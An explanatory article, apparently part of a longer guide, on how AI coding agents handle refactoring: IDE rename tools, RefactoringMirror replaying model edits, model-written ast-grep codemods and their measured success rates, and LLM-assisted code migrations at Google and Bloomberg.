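In Kiro's example, an agent renames the function `get_loose_identifier`, which has eight references and three imports in four files. An agent that edits text searches for the old name, changes the files one by one and misses some references. An agent with the refactoring tool makes a single call. Kiro gives no failure rates, and a second search for the old name would probably reveal the missed references.

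The rename command can also help when nobody has asked for a rename. For example, a style checker may report that `normalizeText` should be `normalize_text`. An agent that treats this as an error in one file may correct the definition and break imports elsewhere, while the rename command updates both.

Go's rename tool takes a file, the symbol's current name and its new name, and finds the symbol's position itself. Its developers preferred this design to an earlier proposal that required a position. They mention computing the edits but not writing them to disk, so the agent may still have to apply them.

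*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that also takes a file and a name. Four of its six language-server tools edit code, including one that renames a symbol throughout the workspace.

According to Serena's *The IDE for Your Coding Agent*, the free version can rename symbols through language servers, but moving or inlining them requires the paid plug-in and a JetBrains IDE. Serena supports its claims by quoting praise from models that had used the tools, which is weak evidence that the tools improve results. Xu found no benchmark supporting Serena's claim that its edits save tokens.

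None of these pages describes a dedicated Extract Method tool. Kiro's page describes extraction, inlining and changes to a method's parameters as "prime candidates" for later versions. An agent breaking up a long method will therefore usually write the new code itself, even though IDEs have long had a command for this. Xu's experiments also showed that an agent may keep searching and editing text even when it has better tools.

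### The model edits and the IDE repeats the refactorings

An agent may produce a good refactoring with a small bug in it. Instead of rejecting the whole edit, a program can work out which refactorings the model made and have an IDE perform them again on the original code. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring*, built a tool for this called RefactoringMirror:

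1. The model receives a Java file and returns a refactored version.
2. ReExtractor, a program that detects refactorings, compares the two versions and lists the operations, such as "extract variable".
3. RefactoringMirror works out the details of each operation, such as the expression that moved into the variable and the variable's name.
4. IntelliJ IDEA performs these operations on the original file.

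The result keeps the model's ideas but none of its text, except for names it chose. Any change that isn't a recognised refactoring disappears.

In one example from the version-control library JGit, GPT-4 correctly replaced a variable with the expression assigned to it, but it also shortened a nearby `if` statement and dropped a check for a missing value. Without that check, the new code would stop with an error when a branch was missing, a case the original code handled. A refactoring detector can find the correct replacement, and an IDE can apply it to the original code without the faulty change.

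Of the 313 refactorings that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro produced in the study, 18 changed what the code did and four didn't compile. These 22 faulty results contained 35 separate refactorings, because the models often made more changes than requested. ReExtractor detected 33 of the 35, and IntelliJ IDEA successfully repeated 32. Three experts found no remaining bugs. The abstract gives 94.3% as the share of refactorings identified and reapplied, but that is the detection rate, and only 91.4% were reapplied.

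The IDE could repeat every detected refactoring except one, which replaced an `if` statement with a shorter conditional expression. The researchers' program had no command for that change. Such gaps will be common if models make refactorings that engines don't support.

These 2024 results come from old models and changes within a single Java file. The tool was tested only on the 22 faulty cases, so how many of the 291 correct ones it would lose wasn't measured. The tool also can't judge whether a refactoring is worthwhile, so if a model gives a method a meaningless name, the IDE will still safely apply that name everywhere.

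Even a version of RefactoringMirror that handled whole projects would lose part of a correct rename of `Invoice.total()`. If the model's edit made all ten changes, the detector would find one rename and the IDE would update the eight references, but the tool would discard the edit to the template. An agent would have to keep such edits separate and apply them afterwards.

### The model writes a codemod

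A codemod is a program that rewrites code by fixed rules. Codemods are useful for repeated changes that have no IDE command, and a model can write one after seeing one or a few examples.

Suppose the billing project contains many expressions like `invoice.net() + invoice.tax()`, and the team wants to replace them with `invoice.total()`. For ast-grep, a tool that matches patterns in the syntax tree, the rule could look like this:

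```yaml
id: use-invoice-total
language: java
rule:
  pattern: $INV.net() + $INV.tax()
fix: $INV.total()
```

`$INV` is a placeholder that matches any expression. Because it appears twice in the pattern, both places must contain the same code, so the rule won't combine one invoice's net price with another's tax. But the rule misses `invoice.tax() + invoice.net()`, where the order is reversed.

A more general rule could cause damage. The body of `total()` is `return net() + tax()`. If the pattern also matched this line, the rule would make `total()` call itself until the program crashed. A developer can notice this by trying the rule on a few files first:

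1. The developer or the model changes a few places by hand.
2. The model writes a rule from these examples.
3. The codemod tool runs the rule on other files, and the project compiles and runs its tests.
4. The model corrects the rule if it changed too much or too little.
5. The tool runs the rule on the whole repository.
6. The team searches for remaining cases and edits them separately.

Patterns like this one don't specify the type of `$INV`, so a rule that replaced `$OBJ.total()` with `$OBJ.amountDue()` would also rename calls on carts. OpenRewrite, a codemod framework, works on syntax trees that also contain type information, so its programs, called recipes, can change a method in one class without changing a method of the same name in another. Thoughtworks recommends that teams explore such tools for use with agents.

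### How often model-written rules work

In *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write transformation rules from a single example of a code change. They gave three models a human developer's change, along with eight sample rules, and asked for rules in ast-grep, Comby or GritQL. They then ran each rule on the old code and compared the result with the developer's version.

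The table shows the ast-grep results for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models. The paper counts matches only among the rules that ran, so the last column combines the match rate with the share of rules that ran.

| Type of change | Examples | Rules that ran | Matched, of those that ran | Matched, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections to library calls, Python | 43 | 93.0% | 67.5% | 63% |
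| One-statement bug fixes, Java | 528 | 85.6% | 62.5% | 53% |
| Larger bug fixes, Java | 427 | 78.4% | 49.4% | 39% |
| Larger bug fixes, Python | 559 | 82.6% | 54.1% | 45% |
| Switching libraries, Python | 605 | 81.2% | 57.6% | 47% |
| Moving from Java 8 to Java 11 | 45 | 73.3% | 51.5% | 38% |

Many rules failed for trivial reasons, such as an explanatory comment that the tool couldn't read or a missing separator between two rules. An agent could see the error message and try again, but the models in this study had only one attempt.

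When a rule ran but produced different code from the developer's, the result was usually wrong. Allain and colleagues ran the projects' tests on these results for the two sets of larger bug fixes. The highest pass rate was 17.9% (38 of 212), for GPT-5.4 with ast-grep on the Python fixes.

Matching one example is also weak evidence that a rule is useful elsewhere. The researchers applied the successful rules to all examples in the same collection. On both collections of larger bug fixes, GPT-5.4's ast-grep rules typically matched only one or two places, because a bug fix is often specific to one function. On the library changes, they matched a median of ten places. The researchers didn't check whether the resulting edits were right, so some of these rules may have matched places they shouldn't have.

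An older algorithm replaces every difference between examples with a placeholder. Placeholders made up as much as 62% of the text in its patterns, so the patterns could match nearly any code. Its rules almost always ran in Comby and GritQL, but no more than 36.4% matched the developer's result in any setting.

Given more examples, a model can identify which parts of the code vary. *SPELL*, a tool for moving projects between libraries, has a model write the examples. According to *SPELL* (2026), an existing algorithm infers initial rules from them, and an agent refines the rules into a complete script. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) reports that SPELL achieved a migration rate of 63.3% and that its developers applied it to 18 Python projects. Generating examples avoids collecting real ones, but the agent may then test its rules only on generated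 cases.

### Google's change from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers

Large companies have used models together with fixed rules to migrate thousands of files. Many of these migrations are not refactorings because they change how a program behaves or is built, but they show how to divide such work between models and rules.

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a migration of identifiers from 32-bit to 64-bit integers. The identifiers were approaching 2,147,483,647, the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold, so developers had to change the type wherever the code used them. Google had previously migrated one identifier by text search and manual edits, which took about two years.

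Changing an identifier's type from 32 to 64 bits isn't enough if the program tests the identifier's first bit by shifting it 31 places. The correct shift is now 63. The code still compiles with the old shift but tests the wrong bit.

The new system runs every night:

1. An index of Google's code finds all references to the identifier, then references to those, up to a distance of five.
2. Fixed rules sort the places into those that need a change, those that don't and those that remain unclear.
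3. A Gemini model trained on Google's code receives each whole file, the suspicious lines and an instruction in English. It tries three times per file.
4. A series of checks rejects bad edits. They remove changes that affect only spaces or can't be parsed, ask the model whether the change was necessary, then build the code and run the tests.
5. A developer inspects the result, corrects it if necessary and sends it to the owners of the code.

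Three developers migrated 39 identifiers in 12 months. They submitted 595 code changes, which 306 reviewers from 149 teams examined.

| Who wrote the change | Code changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 214 | 36.0% |
| Model, then corrected by a developer | 229 | 38.5% |
| Developer only | 152 | 25.5% |

The model also wrote 69.46% of the 93,574 edits, which the researchers counted by character. Replacing `1` with `10000000001L` in a test counts as 11 edits, while correcting the shift from 31 to 63 counts as two. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the difficult work the model did.

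The developers estimated that the system halved the time they needed, but they had helped build it and nobody timed a comparison. They still had to deal with changes that only reformatted the code, files too long for the model and tests that had failed before the migration. An earlier paper, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), reports that engineers usually had to revert at least some of the model's edits.

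The two largest migrations needed more than passing tests. Google also released the changes gradually and watched for problems in other systems, and the new tool did not automate that work.

### Google's move to Arm processors

Google's move to Arm processors relied more on fixed programs. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025) covers almost 40,000 commits that prepared software to run on Arm as well as x86, the older type of processor. Google Cloud says many commits could be as simple as one line allowing a job to use Arm. A program called Rosie created these in bulk and guided them through review.

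Google also automated rollback. According to Network World's *Inside Google's multi-architecture revolution*, a monitoring system removed jobs from Arm if they crashed repeatedly or ran slowly, and engineers debugged them later. An AI tool, CogniPort, tried to repair builds and tests that failed on Arm, and succeeded about 30% of the time, according to TechRadar. That is low for a tool working alone, but CogniPort handled problems that the simpler programs had left, and rerunning the build or test shows whether a repair worked.

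### Bloomberg's two migrations

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dividing the work between models and fixed programs. One migration moved C++ projects from an internal build system to the widely used CMake, and the other changed how Python programs package the libraries they need. The results cover pull requests opened by the end of April 2026, at least two months before the researchers counted the outcomes.

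| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | extract data from the old build file | write the new packaging files |
| Checks before the pull request | data format, build, unit tests | packaging rules and a run with `--help` |
| Average model run | 48 seconds | 7.2 minutes |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

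In the C++ migration, the model lists the source files, libraries and settings in a fixed format, and a template turns the list into a CMake file. If the template has a bug, engineers can fix it for all projects at once. For 1,877 highly standardised projects, Bloomberg already had a program that needed no model.

The Python projects varied too much for templates, and the checks were weaker. For example, Python code that imports `PIL` needs a package called `pillow`. If a model picks the wrong package, the project can still build and print its help text, then fail when someone uses it. Bloomberg reduced such errors by using records of the modules that programs had loaded in production. The researchers consider these records essential but didn't measure their effect.

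The difference in checks could explain the difference in merge rates, but the C++ migration also started earlier and had an engineer who helped teams with reviews. In both migrations, teams most often did nothing. The work had no deadline, and the team that owned the code had to review, deploy and take responsibility for it. In 34 of the 51 repositories where developers rejected a packaging change, they later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of those 34 versions reused most of the model's work.

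Corchero and colleagues never let a model decide whether a change was correct. They tried using one to sort the projects by type, but it put the same project in different groups on different runs, so they replaced it with a fixed registry. Google let its model judge whether edits were necessary, which carried little risk because the model could only reject edits at that stage, and the remaining edits still had to pass the build and the tests.

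### Cost, reproducibility and upkeep

For the Flink change from `JoinHint` to `QueryHint`, an agent with a rename tool would need about 24 calls instead of 280 edits. It would still have to find the 24 elements to rename, and Claude Code did that badly.

A codemod saves even more tokens when the same change recurs. In Allain and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 108 to 471 tokens per set of rules, depending on the collection and the rule language. Running the rules on a thousand files uses no more tokens, though the agent may use many more to test and correct them first.

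Refactoring engines and codemods make the same edits each time if the code, settings and tool version stay the same. If other developers change the project during a long migration, a team can discard its old edits and run the codemod again on the latest code instead of resolving conflicts by hand. Reviewers can also read the rule and a sample of its results. The model may still select a different method to move or write a different rule on another run, so a team that wants to repeat a change should save the rule or the list of engine calls, not just the request to the model.

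Each approach also needs maintenance. A refactoring engine needs a language server or IDE that can load and index the project. If the agent edits files as text, the server has to read the new versions before the next refactoring. Agents working in separate copies of a repository may each need their own index.

Bloomberg's Python migration tool contains about 4,300 lines of ordinary Python, 230 lines that connect to the model and 3,600 lines of prompts and reference documents. As models improved, some code that compensated for their mistakes became unnecessary, and the precision of the documents became the main limit. The researchers concluded that dedicated automation wasn't worth building for project types with about 20 or fewer repositories. For those, a model wrote a rough first version for the owners to finish.

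Writing a codemod for a single rename within the billing project would be a waste of effort, but it could be worthwhile if dozens of other repositories used the billing code as a library. Their owners would have to replace `total()` with `amountDue()` when they installed the new version, and the billing team could publish an OpenRewrite recipe that does it for them.
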